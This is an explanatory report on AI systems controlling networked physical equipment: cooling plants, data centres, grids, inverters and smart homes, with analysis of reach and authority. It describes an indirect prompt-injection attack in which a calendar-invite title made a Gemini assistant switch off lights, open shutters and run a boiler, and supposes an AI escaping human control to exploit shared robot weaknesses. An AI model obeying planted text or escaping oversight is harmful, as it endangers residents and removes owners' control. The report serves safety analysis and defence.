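# AI control of connected physical systems: reach, risks and safety engineering

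## What does it mean for AI to control physical systems over a network?

AI control of connected physical systems means that an AI system operates machinery by receiving measurements and sending commands over a network. The machinery may be a chiller in an office basement, a pumping station, a railway signal or a household thermostat. Computers have run such equipment for decades, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. More recently, software trained on data has begun to make some of the decisions, and networks have allowed one piece of software to make them for equipment in many places. Owners want this because it can save energy and labour. Computer security and AI safety researchers worry about it because restoring a backup can't repair physical damage, such as a burnt-out pump, and because one system commanding many devices could do damage on a larger scale than any single operator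 could.

### The control loop

Most automatic machinery uses a control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, motor, breaker or heater) turns the command into a physical change, which the sensor then measures. Returning the result to the controller is called feedback, and a loop with feedback is a closed loop. An open-loop system, such as a toaster on a timer, runs on fixed settings regardless of the result. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a manual mode, in which people do all the controlling. Loops can also be nested, so that one supplies the setpoint for another.

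The cooling plant of a large building is an example of all of this. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one in detail. Fans blow warm indoor air across coils of chilled water. The water absorbs the heat and flows back to the plant, where a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) moves the heat into a second loop of water, and an outdoor cooling tower releases it by evaporation. Each chiller has a setpoint for the water it sends out, say 42°F (about 5.6°C). In the inner loop, if the water comes out warmer than that, the chiller's own controller makes the machine work harder until the sensor reads 42°F again. A rule-based program above this loop, called the sequence of operations, sets how many chillers run and what setpoint each one receives.

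Good rules for that upper program are hard to write because the best settings change with the weather and the number of people in the building. In plant data from Luo and colleagues, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (roughly 700 kilowatts of heat), but less when it needs 800 tons. Running the cooling tower harder uses more power, but it gives the chillers colder water and may save more power than it uses.

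The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, therefore replaced the rules with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing a numerical reward; here, the less energy the plant used, the higher the reward. Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements and draws about 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicts how much energy the plant would use and whether it would break any of 24 further constraints, on things such as water temperatures. The program discards the combinations that look likely to break a constraint and usually sends the one with the lowest predicted energy use, though it sometimes tries a less certain one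 to gather data. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran on alternate days for three months at each of two sites, and the plants used 9% and 13% less energy under the learned controller.

Engineers can guarantee that the controller obeys the 59 rules, because those rules restrict its commands. The 24 limits concern what the water does afterwards, so their protection depends on how accurate the predictions are. The ordinary building management system checked each command from the learned controller and could alter it before passing it to the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the agent left the closed-loop controllers underneath it in place, and that it handed the plant back to the old rules when it had no safe action available.

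A learned system can control such a plant at several levels. Luo and colleagues' controller mostly chose setpoints and left conventional controllers to reach them, but it could also switch some equipment on and off. The agents in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also decided whether each chiller ran. A learned controller could also replace the inner loop and set valve positions or motor speeds directly, leaving no conventional controller underneath to correct a bad command.

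The remaining route involves no electrical connection to the machinery. NIST counts some systems as operational technology even though their sensors aren't connected to any actuator. For example, a sensor reports that a server room is overheating, and someone in the control centre turns on an auxiliary air conditioner. An AI system that writes the alert, orders a spare part or schedules a technician is also part of a control loop, with people and other software serving as its actuators.

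### From the field device to the cloud

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that senses or changes something physical, together with the computers and networks that manage it. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, payroll and customer records. An office can reboot a server at lunchtime, but the operators of an industrial process may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. NIST says IT components usually last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 or longer, so plants often run software that its makers no longer support. OT staff put human safety first and keeping the process running second, while IT staff worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data. OT used to be isolated and use its own protocols, but owners have since moved it onto ordinary network technology to allow remote access and business reporting. NIST warns that this leaves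 it much less isolated from the outside world.

Two common kinds of OT are programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and drives actuators, usually with little human involvement. SCADA is software that operators use to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, a water system or a power grid. A SCADA control centre polls its field sites at set intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, displays their data and sends out new setpoints. A railway can use SCADA to stop a train before it reaches a flooded stretch of track. PLCs and similar devices at each site run the fast local control loops, and many field devices can act on their own programming without waiting for the control centre.

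Industry commonly arranges all this in layers using the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and an industry–university consortium developed in the 1990s. The table below gives the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies. The cooling-plant column is an example added for this report.

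| Level | What sits there | In the cooling plant | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The chiller's own controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: SCADA, operator screens | The program that hands out setpoints | Early warning of equipment faults |
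| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Energy and maintenance records | Predicting repairs, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | The owner's billing and planning systems | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, often on exported data |

The layers help with security because an owner can put a barrier between each pair. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine on the office network at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. In a plant that follows this advice, an AI system on the office network would have to get through every layer in turn before it could move a valve.

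The Purdue diagram is a good guide to how an owner should separate systems, but cloud services make it less reliable as a guide to which paths exist in a given building. NIST also describes a three-tier design for internet-connected industrial equipment, in which business applications issue control commands, a platform that may run in a remote data centre forwards them, and local devices carry them out. Luo and colleagues say the spread of cloud-connected building management systems helps make learned control practical.

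### Narrow controllers and general agents

The phrase "AI control" covers two different kinds of software. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller is narrow, taking in numbers from one plant and putting out 12 settings for that plant. Its makers listed those settings in advance in a configuration file, and its design gives it no way to look for others. It has no concept of a building. It could still do harm, for instance by overworking a chiller, but only through those 12 settings.

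An AI agent is a general-purpose model, usually a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It can read a manual, write a program, query a database, send a message or call another program, including a narrow controller. Its tools and passwords determine what it can do, which may be much more than the person who set it up had in mind. Some control loops in a plant cycle in milliseconds, too fast for an agent that has to generate text before it acts, but the agent can leave those loops to existing controllers and change their setpoints.

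According to CISA, narrow predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3, and language models at the business levels above. CISA also says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. This guidance describes current and recommended practice, but it does not technically limit where an owner can connect an agent.

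### Authority and reach

The damage a bad decision can do depends heavily on who has to approve it. *Authority* here means what a system may do without a person's approval, and it has three broad levels.

At the lowest level of control, the system only advises. CISA's example is a model with read-only access to plant data that recommends when to take a machine out of service for maintenance but cannot stop the machine itself.

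At the middle level, the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. CISA recommends keeping a person in the loop this way wherever AI would actively control equipment, and warns that when a system influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But approval is only a useful safeguard if the person pays attention to what they are approving. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, and operators without that skill are in a poor position to refuse a proposal.

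At the highest level, the system acts alone. By the definition above, the controller described by Luo and colleagues did so within set bounds, although they call its outputs "recommendations". Every five minutes, the building management system, rather than a person, received these outputs and checked them against programmed rules. Authority can also differ between actions in the same plant. The team did not let the controller choose the order in which chillers are rotated, because the effects of that choice unfold over weeks.

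*Reach* is the set of devices a system can send commands to, with or without permission. It depends on cables, passwords and software, while the system's authority depends on what its owners allow. Suppose a system can send commands to a set of devices *R*, and its owners let it command a smaller set *A* without asking. As long as the system follows its instructions, it won't send unreviewed commands outside *A*. If it malfunctions, an intruder takes it over, or it pursues an aim its owners did not give it, it could command any device in *R*. A lock in separate equipment shrinks *R* by blocking commands until a person releases them, but an approval rule that exists only as an instruction to the AI system does not.

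Neither reach nor authority alone is enough to make a system dangerous on a large scale. The cooling controller had full authority over its 12 settings, but it was connected to only one plant, so the worst it could have done was damage some chillers and leave a building hot. If a maintenance assistant were connected to 500 such plants, but an engineer at each had to approve every change, a bad proposal would affect all the plants only if all 500 engineers approved it. If the assistant could act alone, or if one tired engineer handled all 500 approvals, a single error could affect every plant on the same afternoon. The severity would still depend on the equipment and on whether it had independent protection, such as the safety instrumented systems that shut down a chemical plant when it crosses a limit.

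### The world-sized robot

The idea that connected devices form one very large machine owes much to the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, Schneier (2016) compared the internet's sensors to eyes and ears, its actuators to hands and feet, and the computing between them to a brain. A robot is usually defined as something that senses, thinks and acts, and he argued that people were building one the size of the world without realizing it.

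Schneier developed the point the next year in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (2017). The essay opens with an attack in October 2016, in which someone took over insecure webcams, video recorders and routers and used them to knock Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline. The attack broke no machinery, but it showed that one party could command a large number of devices without their owners' permission. He proposed creating a new government agency for technology policy and leaving systems disconnected where engineers cannot secure them well enough for what they can do.

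People who borrow the image of the robot tend to leave out a qualification that both essays make. In 2017 he wrote that the robot has no central brain and no single goal or focus, and that different people control different parts of it. In 2016 he had attributed its behaviour to "millions of tiny goals" and billions of interactions. On this account the danger comes from criminals, careless manufacturers and unplanned surprises, not from any intention of the robot's own.

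After ChatGPT arrived, Schneier returned to the subject in *AI Needs to Be Both Trusted and Trustworthy* (2024), an essay for Wired. He argued that language models had upgraded the "thinking" part and that developers would now begin connecting them to sensors and actuators. He expected this to start small, with devices such as a thermostat that negotiates with the power company. He imagined AI systems later joining into larger ones, with each building a node in a network of power generation and use, a central system piloting all the driverless cars, and factories whose AI calls in humans for repairs that robots cannot do. He still described these AIs as decentralized and did not expect all of this soon, but his emphasis had moved to who controls them. He compared the situation to one in which every executive assistant in an industry worked for the same agency.

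The lack of a central brain has provided some protection. When thousands of owners and programs control a million thermostats, pumps and chargers, the devices' faults mostly occur at different times and push in different directions. A capable AI system with wide reach could become the brain that Schneier described as missing, if it were authorized to act alone or able to act without authorization. It would only need to send enough devices commands that served a single aim, which could come from its operator, an intruder or a fault in its training.

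## How much equipment do learned systems already run?

Learned controllers already run the cooling at some data centres and large buildings without a person approving each command. Power grid operators have been more cautious and mostly use AI for forecasts and advice. The total is hard to estimate because companies tend to report how much energy a controller saved but not how many sites it runs.

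### Google's data centres

Google started with a system that only recommended changes to data centre cooling, and managers decided whether to carry out each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google developed the system in 2016 with its AI subsidiary DeepMind, which announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that data centre operators learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. The operators' approval acted as a safeguard, but they wanted to stop giving it because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could save as much energy without the manual work.

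By August 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Mustafa Suleyman, then DeepMind's head of applied AI, said that to the company's knowledge nobody had deployed an autonomous industrial control system at that scale before.

The controller ran in the cloud and followed much the same five-minute routine as the chiller controller that Luo and colleagues later developed from it. It read thousands of sensors, compared with 50 for the later controller, and chose from billions of possible actions. The program discarded any action that it rated low-confidence or that broke safety constraints written by the operators. It then sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints before passing it to the equipment. This second check gave some protection against faults in the cloud program, because the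 site's operators controlled the local limits.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Besides the confidence estimate and the double check, the system monitored continuously for broken constraints, switched to a neutral state if it found one, made such switches smoothly to avoid sudden changes, and maintained constant communication between the cloud and the site. The older rules remained available as a backup, and an operator could take over at any time. The team also held the controller to a narrow range of operating conditions, which made it safer but gave up some possible savings.

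When direct control began, the plants cooled 12% more efficiently than before. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. One operator said the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. These figures come from the company and compare the plants with their past performance, not with another controller running in the same weeks, so new equipment or milder weather could account for part of the improvement.

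Reviewers disagree about whether to call this reinforcement learning, though the label doesn't change the system's reach or authority. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) uses the term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data centres until a public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of several actions and picks the action with the best forecast. Luo and colleagues, whose team included Google and DeepMind staff, call their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, which is some evidence for the label.

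It is harder to establish how widely the controller is used now. Google reports that its data centres had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 in 2025, meaning they used about 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 units used for computing. Building design, climate and equipment all affect that average, so it doesn't show how many sites the learned controller runs now or how much energy it saves.

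### Commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues' trials with Trane are better evidence of savings, because the learned controller and the ordinary rules alternated at each site. The team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. The 13% saving came from a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, and the 9% saving from a plant that cools part of a university campus.

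Engineers had tuned the ordinary rules before the trials, so the saving at an average plant might be larger. But the learned controller saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, probably because the machines were already running near capacity, which left it fewer choices. Both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the saving might have been smaller over a full summer.

The learned controller could run the plant only after an operator of the building management system turned AI control on. It handed the plant back when it had no permitted command, and it lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. The researchers and Trane could also disable it by hand if its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn AI control back on before it could resume.

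Fitting the controller to each building took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write out every limit as a formula. Some of the limits they listed contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade settings already in use under the ordinary rules. The researchers and Trane had to find these cases and relax the limits.

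Another problem was that the sites had less than a year of records, produced by ordinary rules that rarely varied the settings. Early models therefore learned to predict energy use from the weather and the state of the plant while ignoring the controller's actions, which made them useless for choosing between actions. The team limited the inputs to those most likely to matter and tested the predictions against relationships that engineers already knew. It eventually trained the model only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although the ordinary rules had produced about ten times as much data.

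All this limits how far such a controller can spread. Checking the data went faster at the second site because the team had a checklist from the first, but Luo and colleagues still concluded that large-scale use would require much less engineering per building. They also found that no off-the-shelf algorithm worked without significant changes. In 2022, at least, a company couldn't install the same controller in a thousand chiller plants without adapting it to each one.

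Once in place, the controller could work around faulty instruments. In one case the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet that limit, which saved energy. This was harmless as long as the pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have let the water get warmer than 45°F while the sensor still showed it within the limit.

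Few other projects have run in a real building. Most of the earlier research that Luo and colleagues reviewed used only simulations. The exceptions controlled one office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe where learned controllers took over the heating and ventilation in 2020. Their developers first trained them on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the building. The same review covers a system that the telecoms company TELUS launched with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, to regulate temperatures at network sites across Canada. Cooling uses about 40% of the energy at those sites.

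Learned systems also control equipment in homes. Google's Nest thermostats use machine learning to automate energy savings, and the company's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* lists them among the products that help customers cut emissions. Each thermostat affects only one household, and the occupants can adjust it by hand.

### Vehicles and warehouse robots

A learned system can operate many machines either as separate copies, one in each machine, or as a single program that controls them all. A carmaker can put a copy of the same driving model in every vehicle it sells, where each copy reads that car's sensors and controls only that car's steering and brakes. A warehouse operator can instead use one program to plan the movements of every robot on the floor.

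The model's authority varies between vehicles. With driver assistance, the model steers and brakes while a person in the driving seat watches the road and takes over when needed. A driverless taxi has nobody in that seat. In both cases, the company can change how the whole fleet drives by sending out new software, so the company, or anyone who gains control of its update system, has much wider reach than any single copy of the model.

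### Power grids

The United States has about 140 main and backup control centres for its transmission network, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024). Staff there keep supply equal to demand and hold voltage and frequency within limits. A wrong command from a control centre could affect far more people than a fault in one building's cooling.

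Grid operators have been slow to hand control decisions to AI. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes AI tools for electricity as promising but still at the pilot stage. It cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations. Daily operations include tasks such as forecasting demand, so the share that lets AI command equipment is probably much smaller. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advised them.

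*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, divides the uses of AI into detection, prediction, control and business tasks. A detection system might look for damaged equipment in drone photographs, and a prediction system might estimate which transformers will overload in a heat wave. Neither operates equipment directly, so their errors can cause harm only if a person or another program acts on the output, for instance if staff schedule too little generation because a demand forecast was too low.

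Two AI tools that US grid operators were testing or preparing to test in 2025 are advisory and send no commands to equipment. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of the state's grid, was testing an assistant called Genie. It reads reports of planned and unplanned outages, compares them with weather and SCADA data, and explains the likely effects to staff in plain language. The Southwest Power Pool was working with Hitachi and the chipmaker NVIDIA to speed up the studies it must complete before a new power plant can connect. These take 18 to 27 months, and the operator thought AI could shorten them by up to 80%. It planned the first pilots for the winter of 2025–26, and applicants could still choose a conventional study.

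Choi and colleagues, most of them at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), describe a more ambitious adviser called eGridGPT, intended partly to help operators in emergencies. The team estimates that transmission operators may have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 normally. No one can read that many or work out which ones share a cause.

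In the team's design, an operator asks eGridGPT a question, and a language model writes a short program that fetches the relevant files and runs an analysis. If the analysis predicts a cascade of outages, the model can write another program to test remedies, such as changing power plants' output or switching a line. A digital twin of the grid then checks whether the remedies would work. NREL's version covers the grid that serves western North America, with 8,387 substations and 11,006 lines in its 2019 model. The operator sees the options and decides what to do.

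eGridGPT is limited to advice because its designers have not connected it to live control software. A language model that can write programs and run analysis tools could also send commands if someone made that connection, without becoming more capable.

For some tasks, operators have little reason to connect a learned system. Grid operators, for example, need to know the voltages and currents across the network at each moment, and conventional mathematics already calculates these from incomplete measurements. Choi and colleagues say the calculation usually takes less than 60 seconds and succeeds about 99.9% of the time. They propose using AI mainly to run many scenarios in parallel and to cover local networks that have few sensors.

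Some utilities do give AI a more direct role in operating the grid. Stewart and colleagues say the industry is still cautious about full autonomy, but they give the example of Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. Drawing on company and trade-press accounts, they say its system has prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. They also credit the system with sending out repair crews and getting transformers replaced early, so the total doesn't show how much the software achieved on its own. The total also depends on a guess about how many outages would have happened without the system.

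Wildfire protection is a clearer case of AI directly commanding equipment. In fire-prone regions such as California, AI models detect abnormal conditions near power lines, and their warnings can trigger commands to cut the power or adjust protective equipment. These systems control only a narrow set of actions. Cutting power needlessly is usually safer than leaving a sparking line live, though it still leaves people without electricity.

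Stewart and colleagues put real-time control of the grid's protective equipment in their highest risk category. An attacker who fed false measurements to an AI doing this job could make it disconnect parts of the grid that were working normally. They advise human supervision for any AI that controls a transmission breaker (a large switch that can take a high-voltage line out of service), but would let an AI that writes text messages about outages run by itself.

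There are many more devices at the edges of the grid. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding NVIDIA chips to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI models can run locally. That figure counts devices on the platform, not devices already running AI. The proposed uses range from making local forecasts to adjusting voltage. CSIS also describes virtual power plants, in which software coordinates rooftop solar panels, electric cars, thermostats and industrial equipment to support the grid. The US Department of Energy projects that these plants could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030.

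### Reach against authority

None of these systems combines wide reach, high authority and control over more than one sector.

| System | Reach | Authority | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling controller (2018) | Several data centres | Acts alone within set limits | Data centres |
| Luo and colleagues' controller | Two chiller plants | Acts alone once staff switch it on | Buildings |
| Driver-assistance fleet | One car per copy; the whole fleet through updates | Drives under a person's supervision | Road transport |
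| Driverless taxi fleet | One car per copy; the whole fleet through updates | Drives alone | Road transport |
| Warehouse robot planner | The robots on one floor | Directs robots without approval of each move | Warehousing |
| Genie in California | No equipment | Advises | Power grid |
| eGridGPT | A simulated grid | Advises | Power grid |
| Wildfire detection | Monitored power lines | Can trigger a power cut | Power grid |
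| Virtual power plant | Thousands to millions of small devices | Adjusts electricity use and supply within agreed limits | Homes, vehicles and industry |

Driverless fleets come closest to having both wide reach and high authority, but a driving model can only drive. Virtual power plants reach across sectors, since one program can adjust home heating, car charging and factory loads, but their authority is limited. They can change when a car charges or send a factory a request to use less power, but they can't steer the car or run the factory's machines.

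## How could one system reach many installations?

One system could control many installations in four ways. A developer could install copies of one model at many sites. A manufacturer could command every unit it has sold through its cloud service or software updates. An aggregator or an AI agent could hold accounts on many separate services. Or someone could gain access without permission, often by breaking into one of these arrangements.

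The danger depends partly on whether the devices would act as one system or only behave alike. They act as one system if a single decision-maker chooses their commands together, or if they exchange messages and adjust to each other. If each device just runs the same program on its own readings, they only behave alike, as when a thousand identical thermostats turn the heating on during a cold morning without any information about each other. A shared trigger, such as a date written into the program, can still make such devices do harm at the same moment, but nobody can redirect them halfway through or hold some back until the others are ready.

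### Copies of one model

Suppose a company trains a controller for chiller plants and installs a copy on a computer in each of 1,000 buildings, where it runs only that building's plant. Each building's owner can command the copy there and switch it off. The company shaped the controller's behaviour during training, but can't send a copy new instructions unless the owner gives the company a connection.

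For all 1,000 plants to fail together, the model would need a flaw that its developer missed in testing. The conditions that expose the flaw, such as a heatwave, would have to occur at many sites at once, and the local checks at each site would have to let the bad commands through. Chiller plants have some protection for now because they differ so much that Luo and colleagues had to adapt their controller to each building. Cars have less, because a carmaker can fit the same sensors, brakes and driving model to every vehicle on a production line.

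Copies of an AI agent that cannot communicate are only similar, but if they could email each other or write to a shared file, they could divide up a task and act together. A supplier might also run all the "copies" in its own data centre, where it could change them all at once.

An intruder could also break into separate copies and command them as one system. A method that works on one copy would probably work on the others. One of the worst cases in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, is that a hostile state, or an AI system that has escaped human control, could exploit a weakness that many robots share.

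### The manufacturer's cloud

When someone starts a household device from a phone, the command usually goes through the manufacturer's servers, which check the user's identity and forward the command. The device accepts the command because it comes from those servers, and generally cannot check whether the owner requested it. The manufacturer can therefore send commands of its own.

It can also replace the device's program through a software update. Many devices check a digital signature to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. This blocks forged updates, but not a harmful update that the manufacturer has signed. The harm can be accidental, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

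On this route, the manufacturer can command the devices, as can any employee with the right credentials and any government that can compel the company. The devices can cause harm without any failure in the owner's building if the manufacturer's internal controls break down or the manufacturer decides to do harm. The devices can act as one system while they stay connected, because the server can send each one a different command and see the result.

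Governments worry about this route mainly because of solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. Manufacturers can often reach inverters over the internet to maintain and update them. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told the German broadcaster DW that every inverter company has "something like a kill switch" (*Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk*, 2026). Operators normally use such functions for safety or to stabilise the grid. DW reported that a handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Podewils said control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption.

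Ten gigawatts is less than 5% of 220, so a single large manufacturer could probably reach that much. But capacity is the most that the panels can produce, and switching off the inverters at night would remove no solar power. Podewils also speaks for European manufacturers, who would gain from limits on their Chinese competitors. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The European Commission has nevertheless stopped EU funds from paying for these inverters, while leaving existing units in place.

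Owners can block this route with a firewall, and utilities typically do. Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* (2025) raised the possibility that some inverters can bypass it. Two unnamed people said that US experts had taken equipment apart and found communication devices missing from the product documents. One said that some batteries contained undocumented cellular radios. In the version reprinted by The Watch, a US defence magazine, neither source would name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy said that undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them.

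This is weak evidence of a deliberate back door. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. The inverters' ordinary connections are better documented. In July 2026 a US government panel concluded that weaknesses in those connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off, according to a notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator, titled *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026).

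In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. The hardware and software came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, described the events as unauthorised disabling and noted that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark, a US company whose products contain Deye technology, told heise online that the affected units were Deye-branded and sold without authorisation. It said it had no control over Deye's actions, and offered the owners a possible solution.

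Deye denied it had controlled the inverters remotely. It said each unit regularly checks whether it is authorised for use and displays a warning if the check fails. Its contracts prohibit distributors from selling models without US safety certification in the United States. Deye also said only "a few" units, all in the United States, had shown the message, but the title of BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* names two more countries.

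By Deye's account, each inverter ran the same check and reached the same result without anyone sending a command. Its critics say someone used the manufacturer's connection to turn the inverters off. Owners could not have told from the screen which had happened, and in either case they did not control whether their inverters ran.

### One assistant with many accounts

An aggregator is a company that coordinates devices from many manufacturers. The operator of a virtual power plant, for example, gets customers' permission to adjust their devices and then sends commands through each manufacturer's service. The aggregator can act only within those permissions, and a customer can withdraw consent or a manufacturer can cut off the connection. Customers are paid to have their devices respond together as one system, so an error in the aggregator's software or the theft of its credentials could affect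 several brands at once.

An AI agent can become an aggregator without anyone planning it. A family might let an assistant read its calendar, then its email, and later operate the lights and heating. The assistant can then do anything those accounts allow. Unlike ordinary aggregation software, it can also mistake part of a document for an instruction, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. When an attacker plants text to exploit this, the attack is called *indirect prompt injection*.

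Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used this technique against assistants that run on Gemini, Google's language model. The central model in these assistants plans how to meet a request and passes tasks to specialised agents, including one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, which operates household devices. The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title and later followed the instructions as though the user had given them. In a Tel Aviv flat, the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite*.

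The devices accepted commands from an account that had permission to control them, so the team didn't need to steal a password or find a flaw in the boiler. The failure was in how the assistant decided whose instructions to follow. An attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address.

Nassi and colleagues tested 14 threats, most of them digital, such as stealing emails or deleting appointments. They rated 10 of the 14 as high risk or worse. They put opening the windows in their top category, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the residents, and rated control of the boiler and the lights as only high risk. They used their own scoring scheme and attacked only their own accounts, so the results show that the attacks were possible but not how often anyone has used them. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*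 describes indirect prompt injection as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added defences before the researchers published. The assistant now asks for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, and other programs look for planted instructions and suspicious links. The researchers also proposed preventing an agent that has read outside material from starting another agent, and showing a countdown with a cancel button before an action. They estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower, but they based this on rescoring each attack's likelihood, without trying the attacks again.

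Within one home, the hijacked assistant controls the lights, shutters and boiler as one system. Across many homes, the attack would be much less coordinated. If someone sent the same invitation to a million people, each assistant would act only when its user happened to ask about the calendar, and some might never act. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) examined a related attack from the same study, in which the assistant streamed video of its user, and found that the attacker had no way to send further commands, so everything would have had to be decided in advance.

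The assistant's provider is in a stronger position than any such attacker. Google runs the model behind all of these assistants, so a harmful change to that model could affect every home whose devices it can operate. If an assistant is linked to many accounts and its provider has many customers, one system could reach devices across both brands and households.

### Access without permission

An intruder can take over devices one at a time or attack the service that controls them all. The people behind the October 2016 webcam attack that Schneier described used the first method. Breaking into the central service can be quicker, as the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal discovered by accident in early 2026.

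Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. When his program connected, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, turn on microphones and compile floor plans.

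Each vacuum exchanged messages with DJI over its own channel on a central server, according to Kumari in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*. The encryption worked, but the server checked that Azdoufal's token was valid without checking that he was requesting his own vacuum's channel. Kumari, relying on reporting by The Verge, says he could also control many of the vacuums remotely. A post in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* gives a higher total of more than 10,000 robots. Other products may account for part of the difference, since DJI acknowledges in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that the flaw also affected some of its power stations, which are large portable batteries.

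Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. While his access lasted, he could have sent the vacuums coordinated commands to make them act as one system. The physical damage would have been small, because a vacuum can do little except drive around and clean. The same mistake in a service for heaters or cars would matter much more.

DJI could repair the flaw on its own servers, without asking thousands of owners to install anything. The company says it found the problem itself in late January. A spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw had been fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own review unit, were still sending him data. The first repair had not reached all the servers, according to DroneXL (2026).

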